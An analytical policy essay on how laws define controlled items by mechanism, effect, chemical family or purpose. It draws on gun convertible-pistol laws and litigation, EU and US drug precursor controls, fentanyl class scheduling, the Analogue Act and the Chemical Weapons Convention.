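Federal law defines a machine gun by its function, but a gun's function can be described in more than one way. The majority in *Cargill* looked at the movement of the trigger, the dissent at the action of the shooter, and Colorado's legislature at the rate of fire. A rifle with a bump stock is not a machine gun under the first description but is under the second, and it is the kind of weapon a rule about rate of fire is meant to prevent.

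If the law defines a weapon by its mechanism, an examiner can classify a gun by taking it apart, and the classification doesn't depend on who fires it. Manufacturers can predict the classification, which is fair to them but also helps them design a different mechanism with nearly the same effect.

A definition by effect also covers the new mechanism, but someone has to measure the effect. Suppose a legislature banned any rifle that can fire more than 300 rounds a minute (a figure chosen only for illustration). The result would depend on the shooter, and a skilled one might push an ordinary rifle over the limit. A manufacturer could also design a rifle to fire 290. The legislature could avoid choosing a number by banning any device that makes a gun fire faster than before. But that might also cover a lighter trigger that a target shooter fits for accuracy, so the legislature would probably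 need exceptions, and manufacturers would then look for ways to design devices that qualify for them.

### Pistol switches

A switch, also called an auto sear, is a small device that makes a semi-automatic pistol fire continuously while the shooter holds the trigger down. It meets the federal definition of a machine gun on any of these readings, and *Cargill* did not change that. Because a switch has no other purpose, the law treats it as a machine gun even on its own.

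Switches have spread anyway. The number of pistols recovered in crimes that had been modified into machine guns rose by 784% nationwide between 2019 and 2023, to almost nine times the 2019 total, according to Justice Department figures reported in Jefferson Public Radio's *Can California protect its gun control laws?* (2026). The percentage doesn't show how many guns were recovered, and, like the ghost gun counts, it depends on how many of these guns police find and recognise. Even so, it gives no sign that outlawing switches was enough to contain them.

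Some legislatures have turned to the pistol, which is lawful, to control a switch that is already illegal, probably for practical reasons. A switch is small and easy to hide, and people who deal in an illegal device have no reason to keep records. The pistol is much easier to control because it has a serial number and buyers usually get it new from a licensed dealer.

### California's law on convertible pistols

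Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's AB 1127 in 2025. Since 1 July 2026, it has barred licensed dealers from selling or transferring a "semiautomatic machinegun-convertible pistol". According to the California Legislature's *AB 1127*, an analysis of the bill, the term covers a semi-automatic pistol with a "cruciform trigger bar", a cross-shaped part of the firing mechanism. The pistol must also be readily convertible into a machine gun "by hand or with common household tools" and "solely by the installation or attachment of a pistol converter". "Pistol converter" is the law's term for a switch.

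The definition thus covers a pistol only if it has a particular design feature and is easy to convert. Including the trigger bar makes it fairly clear which pistols the law covers, and the law excludes guns that need workshop machinery to convert. But if criminals develop a converter for pistols with another kind of trigger bar, the law will not cover those pistols, however easy they are to convert. The legislature would have to amend the law to add them, as it would with a list.

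The law exempts sales to police and, according to Everytown's *AB 1127 Stops the Spread of DIY Machine Guns in California*, stock that dealers acquired before 1 January 2026. Everytown, which campaigned for the bill, emphasises that manufacturers can return to the market if they change their pistols so that switches no longer work. State officials similarly describe the law as an instruction to redesign, not a ban on Glocks.

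Glock announced a redesigned line, the V Series, in October 2025. But in August 2026, gun owners challenging the law argued that its definition still effectively covers every factory-stock Glock semi-automatic and many similar pistols from other companies, according to AmmoLand's *California’s New Glock Ban Returns to Judge Who Blocked Handgun Roster* (2026).

California's other gun laws make redesign harder than Everytown suggests. Dealers there may generally sell only handgun models on a roster approved by the state's Department of Justice. Older Glocks remained on sale because the roster exempted models already on it, but newer versions did not qualify. A pistol redesigned to satisfy AB 1127 might therefore still be unavailable, because it would be a new model. The state's claim that it wants safer Glocks, not fewer, would be more convincing if such a pistol could easily be added to the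 roster.

AB 1127 also puts pressure on manufacturers through the civil courts. California already requires gun companies to take "reasonable controls" over their business. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1127* (2025), the bill extends this duty to measures that prevent people from fitting converters. Chicago took a similar approach in March 2024 when it sued Glock, alleging that the company knew how easily criminals could convert its pistols and had failed to change the design. Such lawsuits don't require a legislature to define a convertible pistol in advance, but it is harder for a manufacturer to predict whether a court will find that it acted reasonably.

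### The challenges in court

Gun owners, the National Rifle Association and two other gun-rights groups sued California in October 2025, days after the governor signed the bill. Their complaint, *Jaymes v. Bonta* (2025), relied on *District of Columbia v. Heller*, the 2008 case in which the Supreme Court called the handgun "the quintessential self-defense weapon". They argued that a state may not ban the sale of a popular type of handgun. This goes somewhat further than *Heller*, which struck down a ban on handguns in general, whereas Californians can still buy other pistols. But the roster limits which other pistols they can buy, and that strengthens the plaintiffs' case.

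The judge dismissed the case in April 2026 at the request of both sides, according to Firearms Policy Coalition's *Jaymes v. Bonta*. By then the dispute had moved to an older lawsuit about the roster, *Renna v. Bonta*. Its judge, Dana Sabraw, had found in 2023 that several of the roster's requirements were probably unconstitutional. On 4 August the plaintiffs asked him to suspend AB 1127 as well, and he scheduled a hearing for 4 September.

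The Justice Department brought its own suit on the day the law took effect, under a 1994 statute that prohibits patterns of unconstitutional conduct by law enforcement officers. It argued that police would violate Californians' rights by enforcing the pistol law, though the law's supporters can cite the department's own figures on converted pistols. Judge Monica Ramirez Almadani refused an emergency order on 9 July. Legal Newsline's *Judge nixes Trump DOJ’s bid for quick block on California ‘Glock Ban’* reports that she did not rule on the Second Amendment but doubted whether the department could use the statute to attack a state law in this way. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. State Of California* shows that she set a hearing for 8 September on the department's request for a longer-lasting injunction and the state's motion to dismiss.

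Federal judges have disagreed about similar laws elsewhere. Connecticut banned the advertising and sale of newly made pistols that can be "readily" converted into automatic weapons. According to Law360's *Glock Says Conn. Ban On 'Convertible Pistols' Is Too Vague*, Glock argued that the law should not apply to its pistols and that, if it did, it was too vague. California's law is harder to challenge as vague because it refers to a particular trigger bar, but that also means manufacturers can see exactly what to change.

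Judge Kari Dooley blocked the Connecticut law on 30 September 2026, hours before it was due to take effect. Under current Supreme Court doctrine, a state must show that a gun law fits the country's historical tradition of regulation. Connecticut Public's *Judge pauses CT ban on the sale of guns* (2026) reports that the state pointed to limits on machine guns and to early "proving laws", which set specifications for guns or required an inspection before sale. Dooley did not think these were enough at this stage. Proving laws are an imperfect comparison because they presumably protected buyers from guns that might burst, while Connecticut wants to protect other people from what a buyer might do. But a founding-era law about converting a pistol into a machine gun would be hard to find, because neither semi-automatic pistols nor machine guns existed then.

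In Maryland, by contrast, Judge Richard Bennett refused in September to suspend a law that bans making, selling, buying or receiving convertible pistols. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets Marylanders keep the ones they already own, according to CBS News' *Maryland's attorney general praises court ruling keeping state's "Glock ban" in effect* (2026). Those pistols will remain as easy to convert as before, so even if the law survives, it may take years to have much effect on the number that police recover.

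## Why did listing drug precursors one by one fail?

Makers of illegal drugs have got around controls mainly by switching to a closely related chemical each time a government lists the precursor they were using. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025) traces more than a decade of this in Europe. The Commission wrote it to support a proposal for new precursor laws, so it had a reason to stress the failings of the old ones, but the sequence of events is fairly clear.

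### How the lists work

The lists go back to the UN Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances, which governments adopted in Vienna in December 1988. The Convention names chemicals in two tables and requires governments to supervise the trade in them, with stricter rules for Table I. It stops short of a ban because most precursors also had lawful uses. A United Nations (1988) draft, for example, put ephedrine, an ingredient of cold medicines, on its first list and acetone, an everyday solvent, on its second.

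Manufacturers, importers, exporters, wholesalers and retailers must tell the authorities about suspicious orders for chemicals in either table. For Table I chemicals, an importing country can also require the exporting country to tell it in advance who is sending a shipment, who will receive it, how much it contains and when it will leave. Officials can use these details to check whether the buyer exists and has any use for that much of the chemical.

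The United Nations Convention requires evidence that people are using a chemical to make drugs before governments add it to the tables, so the list normally lags behind drug makers' choices. The drafters did expect some substitution. Police may let a suspect shipment travel on under watch to find out who is behind it, and the Convention allows this "controlled delivery" for chemicals in the tables "or substances substituted for them". But the duties on traders cover only the chemicals named in the tables.

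The EU applies the Convention through two regulations, one for trade inside the Union and one for trade with other countries. They sort chemicals into four categories. Category 1 contains those that form the core molecule of a drug, and Category 3 contains bulk chemicals with widespread lawful uses. Depending on the category, traders may need a licence, secure premises and a declaration of intended use from each customer. Lawful users in the EU use about 10.6 million tonnes of listed precursors a year, so officials rely on traders to notice the few suspicious orders.

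Traders report few suspicious transactions. In 2023, sixteen member states together counted 324 reports. Three countries received about two-thirds of these, and seven reported none. In the same year, the authorities made about 1,900 seizures of traditional precursors diverted from lawful trade. One reason for the low number of reports may be that national authorities share their guidance on suspicious orders, and their watchlist of unlisted chemicals, only with traders they trust. Wider circulation would help honest firms, but it would also show traffickers which chemicals officials are watching.

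A designer precursor has no known lawful use outside research, so there are hardly any honest traders who could report it. Smugglers label it as another product and use false company names and addresses.

### A chain of substitutes

Since the 1990s, the EU has controlled BMK, a key precursor of amphetamine that makers of fragrances and flavourings also use. Designer precursors began to appear around 2010. The EU listed one of them, APAAN, in late 2013, and seizures of it dropped sharply. In 2018 another, APAA, emerged. Traffickers expected the EU to list it and moved on to a third, MAPA, before the EU had acted against either. The EU listed both in 2020. Seizures of them fell too, but the European Commission reported that criminals were already preparing the next set. The EU added EAPA in 2022 and DEPAPD in 2023.

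Two other relatives of BMK remained easy to get after the EU listed them in 2020. The Commission says this was because they were not yet under international control. Producers outside Europe could presumably still make and ship them without breaking their own countries' laws.

Listing a substance can easily take a year, because the Commission has to publish a draft for comment and notify trading partners, and the European Parliament and the Council then have two months to object. Drug makers can design a replacement in less time, and they learn from the public consultation which chemical they will soon have to give up. As long as they can design substitutes faster than the EU can list them, some unlisted chemical will always be available. Cutting the procedure from twelve months to six would help only if a substitute took more than six months to develop.

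Officials also have trouble recognising a new chemical when they find it. It may have no standard name, no registry number and no customs code of its own. Police test samples with devices that compare a chemical's spectrum with a stored library, so they cannot identify a substance that is not in the library.

Member states may act against unlisted chemicals under a catch-all clause, but few have adopted the necessary measures.

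### What the seizures measure

The Commission's figures cover key precursors, which contain the core molecule of a drug. The amounts are in tonnes.

| Year | Designer precursors | Traditional precursors |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 18.4 | 4.6 |
| 2013 | 53.4 | 37.3 |
| 2014 | 11.7 | 3.4 |
| 2015 | 7.2 | 8.9 |
| 2016 | 15.6 | 6.6 |
| 2017 | 35.6 | 13.9 |
| 2018 | 70.3 | 10.7 |
| 2019 | 38.9 | 14.0 |
| 2020 | 36.1 | 6.5 |
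| 2021 | 16.6 | 7.3 |
| 2022 | 40.8 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 131.1 | 14.2 |

Designer precursors made up about nine-tenths of the precursors seized in 2023, whether the total is the 142.5 tonnes given in the Commission's text or the 145.3 tonnes that the figures in its chart add up to. Their share was already about four-fifths in 2012, when the series begins, so most of the switch away from traditional precursors had probably happened before then. Since 2012, seizures of designer precursors have grown about sevenfold and seizures of traditional ones about threefold.

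Seizures of designer precursors fell from 53.4 to 11.7 tonnes in the year after the EU listed APAAN, and did not pass their 2013 level until 2018. They fell by more than half after the 2020 listings, but by 2022 they were higher than before those listings. These totals are weak evidence that the first listing gained the authorities about four years and the later ones only about one, because they also include precursors of ecstasy and other drugs, and a few large shipments can change them a great deal. Seizures of traditional precursors rose from 4.6 to 37.3 tonnes and fell back to 3.4 within two years, which changes in production are unlikely to explain.

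Seizures are a weak measure of supply because, like the ghost gun counts, they depend on policing. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *The Mekong methamphetamine economy* notes that politics, budgets and operational decisions influence seizures, and that an absence of seizures does not prove an absence of supply. European law also distorts the figures, because under the regulation on external trade, officials can stop an unlisted chemical at the border but cannot seize it. Listing a chemical should therefore increase seizures of it if traffickers carry on as before. Seizures fell instead, which is fairly good evidence that traffickers had moved to something else, though not that they were making less of the drug.

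The authorities also miss most of the supply. To make the amphetamine-type drugs that Europeans consumed in 2022, producers would have needed roughly 200 to 380 tonnes of key precursors, depending on the method. Authorities seized about 48 tonnes of these precursors that year, between an eighth and a quarter of that amount. The true share seized is probably lower, because Europe also makes these drugs for export. A Dutch study that the Commission cites estimated that the Netherlands alone produced 614 tonnes of amphetamine-type drugs other than ecstasy in 2017, when people in the EU consumed about 118 tonnes of amphetamine.

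Traffickers can replace a newly controlled chemical with one that has been controlled for years, if enough of the older one can still be diverted from lawful trade. UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, reports that methamphetamine makers relied increasingly on chemicals related to BMK between 2014 and 2021. After some of these came under international control, traffickers in some countries seem to have gone back to ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which governments had controlled for decades. Those two made up about two-thirds of the methamphetamine precursors that authorities seized in 2024.

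### Medicines, mixtures and blister packs

Some of that leakage came from exemptions. The 1988 draft of the Convention's precursor article excluded "pharmaceutical preparations", as well as other mixtures if nobody could easily recover the listed chemical from them "by readily applicable means". Officials therefore had to judge how much work it would take to recover the chemical from a mixture, much as the gun agency judges how much work remains on an unfinished frame, but they did not have to do this for medicines. Without an exemption for medicines, a rule aimed at illicit drug makers would have applied to every pharmacy that sold cold tablets.

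*Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) describes a series of similar exemptions in American law. A 1988 act regulated ephedrine and pseudoephedrine as bulk powder but not in processed forms such as tablets. Congress restricted over-the-counter ephedrine products in 1993. In 1996 it tightened the rules on products containing precursors but exempted blister packs, and in 2000 it lowered the permitted amounts but kept the exemption. After each law, methamphetamine producers switched to whatever form was still exempt. By the early 2000s many American laboratories were using ordinary cold medicines.

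The chemical's form and packaging changed during this period, but the chemical itself hardly did. Lawmakers presumably thought that few criminals would bother with thousands of small packs. Small laboratories evidently did, though a large operation might not have.

The EU now treats a mixture as a listed substance if people can easily use or extract the listed chemical by "readily applicable or economically viable means". This test covers more than a fixed list of products would, but national authorities disagree about which mixtures qualify, so a company may need a licence for a mixture in one member state and not in another. Medicines containing ephedrine or pseudoephedrine count as listed precursors only in trade with countries outside the EU.

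### What the American controls achieved

Researchers have studied methamphetamine in the United States far more closely than any other case. In *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray reviewed 26 quantitative studies, of which 20 came from the United States and 23 dealt with methamphetamine. Most of the studies compared trends before and after a new control. The reviewers classed 14 of the 37 interventions studied as effective and the other 23 as ineffective.

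The best-known success came in May 1995, when the US Drug Enforcement Administration closed two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the precursors for the country's methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) found in *The War on Drugs* that the price of the drug then tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by 50%, admissions for treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. Admissions for heroin and cocaine did not change, which makes a general shift in drug use a less likely explanation. They found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

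Most of these effects were temporary. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were nearly back to theirs within eighteen. Other suppliers had apparently taken over by then.

The cold-medicine laws were more typical legislation. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted the sale of medicines containing ephedrine or pseudoephedrine. The laws limited how much a customer could buy and made shops keep the products out of reach. Most also required identification, and 24 states required shops to log buyers. A federal law extended similar rules to the whole country in 2006. Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could compare states that already had a law with those that did not yet, while allowing for each state's existing trend.

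They estimated that the laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36% and domestic production by about 25%. They found no rise in price after adjusting for quality, no significant change in positive drug tests at workplaces or hospitals, and no change in drug arrests. They attribute this to users getting methamphetamine from elsewhere, mainly Mexico. A later study by Freylejer and Orr, which Giommoni and colleagues summarise, supports this explanation. It found that the controls more than doubled the cost of making the drug in the United States, but extra imports cancelled 62% to 83% of the effect on prices.

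Having fewer laboratories was still a real gain, since they produce toxic waste. But Pharmaceutical Commerce's *GAO study and consumer polls find conflicting results in limiting pseudoephedrine access* (2013) reported that laboratory incidents were rising again by 2013, partly because of "smurfing". In smurfing, several people each buy a small, legal amount and then pool it. They accumulate a listed chemical rather than switch to an unlisted one, so listing more chemicals does not stop them. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that some states introduced electronic systems that check purchases against the legal limit. Such a system can catch one person buying in ten shops, but it is much less likely to catch ten people who each stay under the limit.

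Mississippi went further in 2010 and made these medicines available only by prescription. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker compared the state's results with an estimate, based on other states, of what would have happened without the law. The number of small laboratories fell, but they found no evidence that the price of methamphetamine changed. They concluded that the law was unlikely to affect use much, because production may move to another state.

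### Whether a temporary shortage is worth having

Precursor controls may still be useful. Giommoni and colleagues argue that even a temporary disruption can prevent a good deal of harm, and they found no evidence that users switched to other drugs. In the 1995 case, if hospital admissions fell by half and then rose steadily back to their earlier level over eighteen months, the shortage prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions.

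However, the count of 14 effective interventions is less impressive than it may seem. It includes both the 1995 closure of the suppliers and a federal law that took effect that year, and the studies of each probably measured some of the same fall. Much of the evidence also comes from one group of researchers. James K. Cunningham led twelve of the studies examined in *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024). The newest intervention in the systematic review dates from 2010, so these studies provide little evidence about a market in which designer precursors are common.

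Blemings and Cunningham (2024), in *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control*, conclude that American controls were probably cost-effective at first. (This is Scott Cunningham, an economist who also worked on the Mississippi study.) In the long run, the controls did less because producers adjusted, but they still inconvenienced people who bought cold medicine lawfully, and that inconvenience may have offset much of the early gain. The Congressional Research Service's *The Legal Regulation of Sales of Over-the-Counter Cold and Allergy Medication* records that opponents of the sales limits raised the same objection, citing people who just wanted to buy medicine at a local shop when they caught a cold.

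This argument is strong against the cold-medicine laws, which burdened millions of buyers and had no measurable effect on drug use. It is weaker against closing a corrupt supplier, because the burden falls mostly on the supplier, and against listing a designer precursor, because almost nobody has a lawful use for one. Some European companies complain that controls on these chemicals have made research slower and more expensive, but they are far fewer than the buyers of cold medicine.

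Listing a designer precursor may not cause even a temporary shortage. The closures in 1995 worked because two firms had a large share of the market and their customers had no replacement ready. European traffickers had begun using MAPA before the EU listed APAA, so there may have been no gap in supply. The Commission gives no figures on the price or purity of amphetamine after each listing, which would be the obvious way to check for a shortage.

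Listing a substitute has worked at least once, when the substitute was obvious. The United States had controlled potassium permanganate, a chemical used to make cocaine, since 1989. American production and exports of sodium permanganate, a direct substitute, surged in the early 2000s, and the government listed it in 2006. The studies in the systematic review associate the 2006 listing with a doubling of the cocaine price and a 32% fall in the number of people who had used cocaine in the past year, with little recovery for at least five years. The reviewers think such large effects need confirmation from other countries, which also get their cocaine from South America and should have seen a similar disruption.

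If the result holds up, the number of available substitutes matters more than the speed of the listing procedure. Cocaine producers seem to have had few alternatives to the two permanganates. But chemists and police told the Commission's evaluators that producers could invent an almost unlimited number of designer precursors, so the Commission now favours listing whole chemical families.

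## Did banning chemical families, analogues and purposes work better?

Listing precursors one at a time failed because drug makers could switch to a close relative of a newly listed chemical. Legislators have tried broader rules that ban whole families of chemicals, substances similar enough to a listed drug, or any chemical held for a forbidden purpose. All of these rules have covered chemicals that nobody had thought to list. There is some evidence that banning a family makes suppliers abandon it, but very little that any of these rules has reduced the total drug supply.

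### Chemical families

Class-wide scheduling means controlling a whole chemical family, defined by a base molecule and specified variations. The European Commission describes two ways to write such a rule. Legislators can name a chemical and add a type of derivative, as in "and its esters", perhaps with a limit on the number of carbon atoms. Or they can give a chemical formula and state which parts can vary and how.

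A formula can cover many substances. One with three open positions covers 64 molecules if each position has four options, and 1,000 if each has ten. Many of these molecules may never have existed, and a few may prove useful.

Governments differ in how broadly they control precursors. The United States controls certain families of amphetamine and fentanyl precursors without limiting the size of the derivatives, and Canada controls derivatives in general. China, which other governments regard as a source of designer precursors, added the esters of two precursors to its controls in September 2024. The Commission found no country that had controlled precursors by formula, although two EU member states had used formulas, together with a list of exempt substances, to control new recreational drugs.

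In March 2024 the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which decides what goes into the tables of the 1988 Convention, moved part of the way towards this approach. The International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors the drug treaties, asked the Commission to list an amphetamine precursor and eight of its esters, along with seven esters of an ecstasy precursor. According to CND Blog's notes on the session, *Item 5. Implementation of the international drug control treaties (Tuesday morning)*, nobody had reported seizing 12 of these 15 esters. The Board argued that drug makers could easily substitute them for the ones police had already found, and that listing them would not harm lawful trade. Fifty states voted for each substance in the amphetamine group, with none against or abstaining.

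Most of these esters did not meet the Convention's requirement for evidence of illicit use, so the Board relied instead on a 2022 resolution in favour of acting before drug makers adapt. The vote might have been harder to win if industry had used any of the esters. States voted on each ester by name, so if a drug maker switched to a ninth ester of the amphetamine precursor, that ester would not be in the tables.

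European seizures give some support to listing chemicals early. Authorities began finding two related ecstasy precursors in 2013, but the EU did not list them until late 2020. Seizures fell from about 8,000 kg a year before the listing to 51 kg in 2023. The EU listed two other precursors, MAMDPA and EAPA, in 2022, within two years of the first seizures. In 2023, MAMDPA seizures were about a tenth of their 2021 level, and authorities seized no EAPA. The European Commission concludes that these newer chemicals had no time to become established. But seizures of the older pair also collapsed, even though the EU took seven years to list them. Total seizures of designer precursors more than tripled between 2022 and 2023, so traffickers who gave up the listed chemicals evidently had others to use.

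### The European proposal

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) would put designer precursors in their own category and ban them by default. Researchers could use small quantities after notifying the authorities, but larger quantities and other lawful uses would require a licence. If someone discovered a lawful use for a banned substance, officials would consider moving it to another category or exempting it.

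Few people would need these exceptions. Lawful use of the designer precursors already on the EU's list came to about 70 kg a year between 2018 and 2022, and only 105 businesses hold licences for them. One company that supplies research compounds to laboratories said it seldom ships more than 10 mg at a time.

Before drafting the proposal, the European Commission compared a narrower and a wider ban.

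| | Narrower ban | Wider ban |
|---|---|---|
| Substances covered | about 100 to 200 | about 300 to 400 |
| Research use | notification for small quantities, licence for larger ones | licence for any quantity |
| One-off cost to firms of checking their products | €7.7 million | €20.5 million |
| Extra cost to national authorities of implementing the ban | about 10% | about 50% |
| Predicted fall in trafficking of designer and other unlisted precursors | about 60% for two years | about 60% for two years |

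The Commission chose the narrower ban. Only 6 of the 27 national authorities that answered a survey wanted to list unseen chemicals as widely as possible, while 13 wanted little or no extension of the practice. Some governments doubted that they could enforce a very broad ban. Traffickers would probably take longer to find a way around the wider ban, but the Commission could not quantify that advantage, so the forecast is the same for both.

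The Commission may have underestimated the costs to firms. It assumed that each of 1,200 licensed companies would spend an hour and a half checking each substance, at €35.65 an hour, which comes to about €64,000 per substance. Its totals therefore correspond to about 120 substances for the narrower ban and 320 for the wider one, near the bottom of each range. A check takes an hour and a half when the substance has a registry number, but firms said they would need 7 to 12 hours for a substance that the law identified only by family or formula. At that rate, 120 substances would cost them between €36 million and €62 million. The Commission expects related substances to be quicker to check together, and search software would help, so the real cost may lie between the Commission's estimate and the one based on the firms' hours.

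The predicted fall of 60% is also uncertain. The Commission based it on earlier listings, using 2020 as the benchmark, but the fall in seizures after the 2020 listings lasted only about a year. The effect of banning a hundred or more substances at once should last longer, because traffickers would have to find both a new chemical and someone to make it. How much longer depends on how many usable chemicals remain outside the ban, which nobody seems to know. Some of those chemicals may produce more toxic waste.

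One of the Commission's planned measures of success is a 60% cut in seizures of unlisted precursors, from an average of 194 tonnes a year. As the Commission acknowledges, listing more chemicals leaves fewer unlisted, so these seizures should fall even if the ban achieves nothing. The Commission also plans to track the retail price and purity of drugs, which would be a better test.

The proposal would also speed up new listings. An urgent listing could take effect before the objection period ended, and the Commission hopes to cut the time between first detection and a response from 14 months to 10. Traffickers could still move faster, so the ban depends mainly on covering the likely substitutes in advance.

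The text was still a proposal on 5 June 2026 (Bąkowski, 2026, *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors*). Parliament and the Council must both agree to it, and the Commission wants the new rules to apply three years after that, to give authorities and firms time to prepare. The ban could therefore hardly take effect before mid-2029.

### Fentanyl-related substances

The United States has more experience with a class-wide ban on finished drugs. Fentanyl is a powerful opioid with medical uses, and illicit chemists had been making variants of it that were not on any list. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration issued a temporary order that placed fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I, the strictest category of controlled drugs. The order covered any unlisted substance that differs from fentanyl through one or more of five specified kinds of chemical change. Congress extended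 the order several times and made the ban permanent in July 2025 with the HALT Fentanyl Act, which also eased the registration rules for researchers working with Schedule I drugs.

The ban probably slowed the invention of new variants. The European Commission cites testimony from the US Justice Department that significantly fewer new ones entered the illicit market afterwards. The department enforces the ban and had an interest in defending it, and China introduced its own class-wide control in 2019, so it is hard to tell how much the American order achieved by itself. But it is plausible that the order helped, because before 2018 sellers of unlisted variants had a legal advantage over sellers of fentanyl, which the order removed.

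Critics object that suppliers moved to other families of opioids. Nitazenes have a different core structure from fentanyl, so the class does not include them, and they began to spread in about 2019. In March 2024, the UN commission listed one of them, butonitazene. According to CND Blog, the World Health Organization advised that its effects are comparable to those of morphine and fentanyl, and that authorities had seized it in several regions. The timing fits the critics' account, but suppliers might have tried nitazenes even without the fentanyl ban.

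The ban also did little about fentanyl itself, which was already illegal to sell without authorisation. American deaths involving synthetic opioids kept rising for several years after 2018. The ban was meant to stop new variants, so the rise in deaths doesn't mean it failed, but slowing new variants is a much smaller achievement than reducing the supply of opioids.

The definition depends only on structure, so prosecutors don't have to prove that a particular variant is dangerous or has any effect at all. This makes the law quicker to apply, but the class can also include inactive substances and perhaps some useful medicines. Researchers can still study them, but only under Schedule I rules.

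### The Analogue Act

Congress had tried another approach in 1986. The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act, usually called the Analogue Act, covers substances with a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II. Most courts also require that the substance have a stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect substantially similar to or greater than the listed drug's, or that the defendant claimed or intended that it would. If the defendant meant the substance for human consumption, federal law treats it as a Schedule I drug.

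Sellers responded by labelling their products as bath salts or plant food and marking them "not for human consumption". These labels don't protect a seller if prosecutors can show that the seller expected customers to take the product.

The Act covers more chemical structures than a family definition because nobody has to decide in advance which variations count. But that decision then comes only after the sale, at a trial where experts for each side compare the substance sold with the banned drug and a jury decides whether the two are similar enough. The verdict doesn't bind the next jury, which may reach the opposite conclusion about the same substance.

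Defendants have therefore argued that the Act is too vague to give fair warning. Chemists have no agreed scale of similarity, and two molecules with similar structures can have very different effects. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado accepted this argument for one drug, after hearing experts disagree about whether its structure was similar to those of banned drugs. Most other courts have rejected it, partly because the requirement of a similar effect narrows the law.

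*McFadden v. United States* (2015) concerned Stephen McFadden, who had supplied "bath salts" containing stimulants to a shop in Virginia. The appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended them for human consumption. The Supreme Court held that he must also have known that he was dealing with a controlled substance. Prosecutors can prove this by showing either that the defendant knew the law controlled the substance, even if he didn't know what it was, or that he knew the features that make it an analogue, even if he believed that it was legal.

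The Court thought this requirement reduced the problem of vagueness. It protects someone who sells a powder without knowing what it contains or that it is illegal. It is less help to a chemist who knows a molecule's exact structure and effects but can't predict whether a jury will call the resemblance "substantial". The gun industry has the same complaint about "readily", although a gun maker can at least ask ATF to classify a product before selling it.

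The Act also works poorly for precursors. A precursor matters because of what someone can make from it, but it may fail the test of similar effect because it may have no effect on a person who swallows it. Prosecutors found the Act slow even for finished drugs, since they had to prove similarity again in each case. The government cited this in arguing for class-wide control of fentanyl variants.

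### The general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed from 1993 and in force since 1997, goes further than any family or analogue rule. It defines chemical weapons to include all toxic chemicals and their precursors, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the treaty. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. Under this general purpose criterion, the treaty covers a new poison as soon as somebody makes it as a weapon.

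A state cannot escape the definition just by claiming a permitted purpose, because the "types and quantities" of the chemical must also be consistent with that purpose. If a laboratory says it needs a nerve agent to test protective masks, a few grams might be consistent with that work, but several tonnes would not. Inspectors can compare a stock with its stated use without proving what anyone intended. The comparison is harder for a chemical that industry uses in bulk, since a large stock may be normal.

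The Convention also covers weapons assembled from parts. In a binary weapon, two less dangerous chemicals stay in separate containers and react to form the poison shortly before or during use. The Convention counts as a precursor any chemical that takes part, at any stage, in making a toxic one, and it expressly includes the key component of a binary system. Its definition of chemical weapons covers chemicals, munitions and specialised equipment "together or separately", so each part can be a chemical weapon by itself if a state holds it for that purpose. A government therefore cannot claim that it has no chemical weapon until the two chemicals are mixed.

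The treaty still has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals and families of chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. The rules are strictest for those with few peaceful uses. Inspectors could not check every toxic chemical, and chemical companies need to know which products they must report. The schedules determine where routine inspection takes place, but they do not limit what the treaty prohibits.

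This difference mattered after the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, England. The agent belonged to the Novichok group, which was not on the schedules at the time. Using it as a weapon already breached the treaty, and in 2019 the members agreed to add agents of this type to the schedules so that the rules on declaration and inspection would also apply. Chlorine is still not on the schedules because it has so many ordinary uses. The general purpose criterion makes it unlawful to use chlorine as a weapon, but it did not prevent the chlorine attacks that international investigators found had taken place in Syria.

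Such a broad definition can also cover conduct that did not concern its drafters. American prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond under the law that implements the treaty after she spread irritant chemicals on a doorknob, a car and a mailbox, hoping to hurt her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover a local assault of this kind. Read literally, the definition would have made many household products chemical weapons whenever someone meant to harm another person with them.

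### Europe's catch-all clause for precursors

The EU's catch-all clause, which let national authorities act against suspicious transactions in unlisted precursors, was also a rule about purpose. The European Commission says it failed because it was optional and few member states adopted the necessary measures, so traffickers could send their goods through a country that had not.

Officials in the countries that did act had trouble finding enough evidence to justify intervening. They can stop a listed chemical once they identify it, but for an unlisted one they need some reason to think the buyer will make drugs with it. Their only evidence may be a parcel with a false label and an invented company name.

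Officials could stop an unlisted chemical in trade with countries outside the EU but could not seize it, so a trafficker might lose time but could keep the chemical and try another route. The separate rule for trade inside the EU allowed seizure in member states that had adopted it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids the first of these problems because its definition binds every member. It also has permanent inspectors, whereas European customs officers have to decide quickly about one parcel among many, and can't compare the quantity with the buyer's needs if the named buyer doesn't exist.

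The Commission wants to give officials more objective signs of a suspicious transaction, such as the chemical being listed in a planned EU database of precursors or the sender giving false information. In its survey, 22 of 26 national authorities supported using false information as a sign. An officer can check a company name or label much more easily than a buyer's intentions, although traffickers would presumably respond by making their paperwork more convincing.

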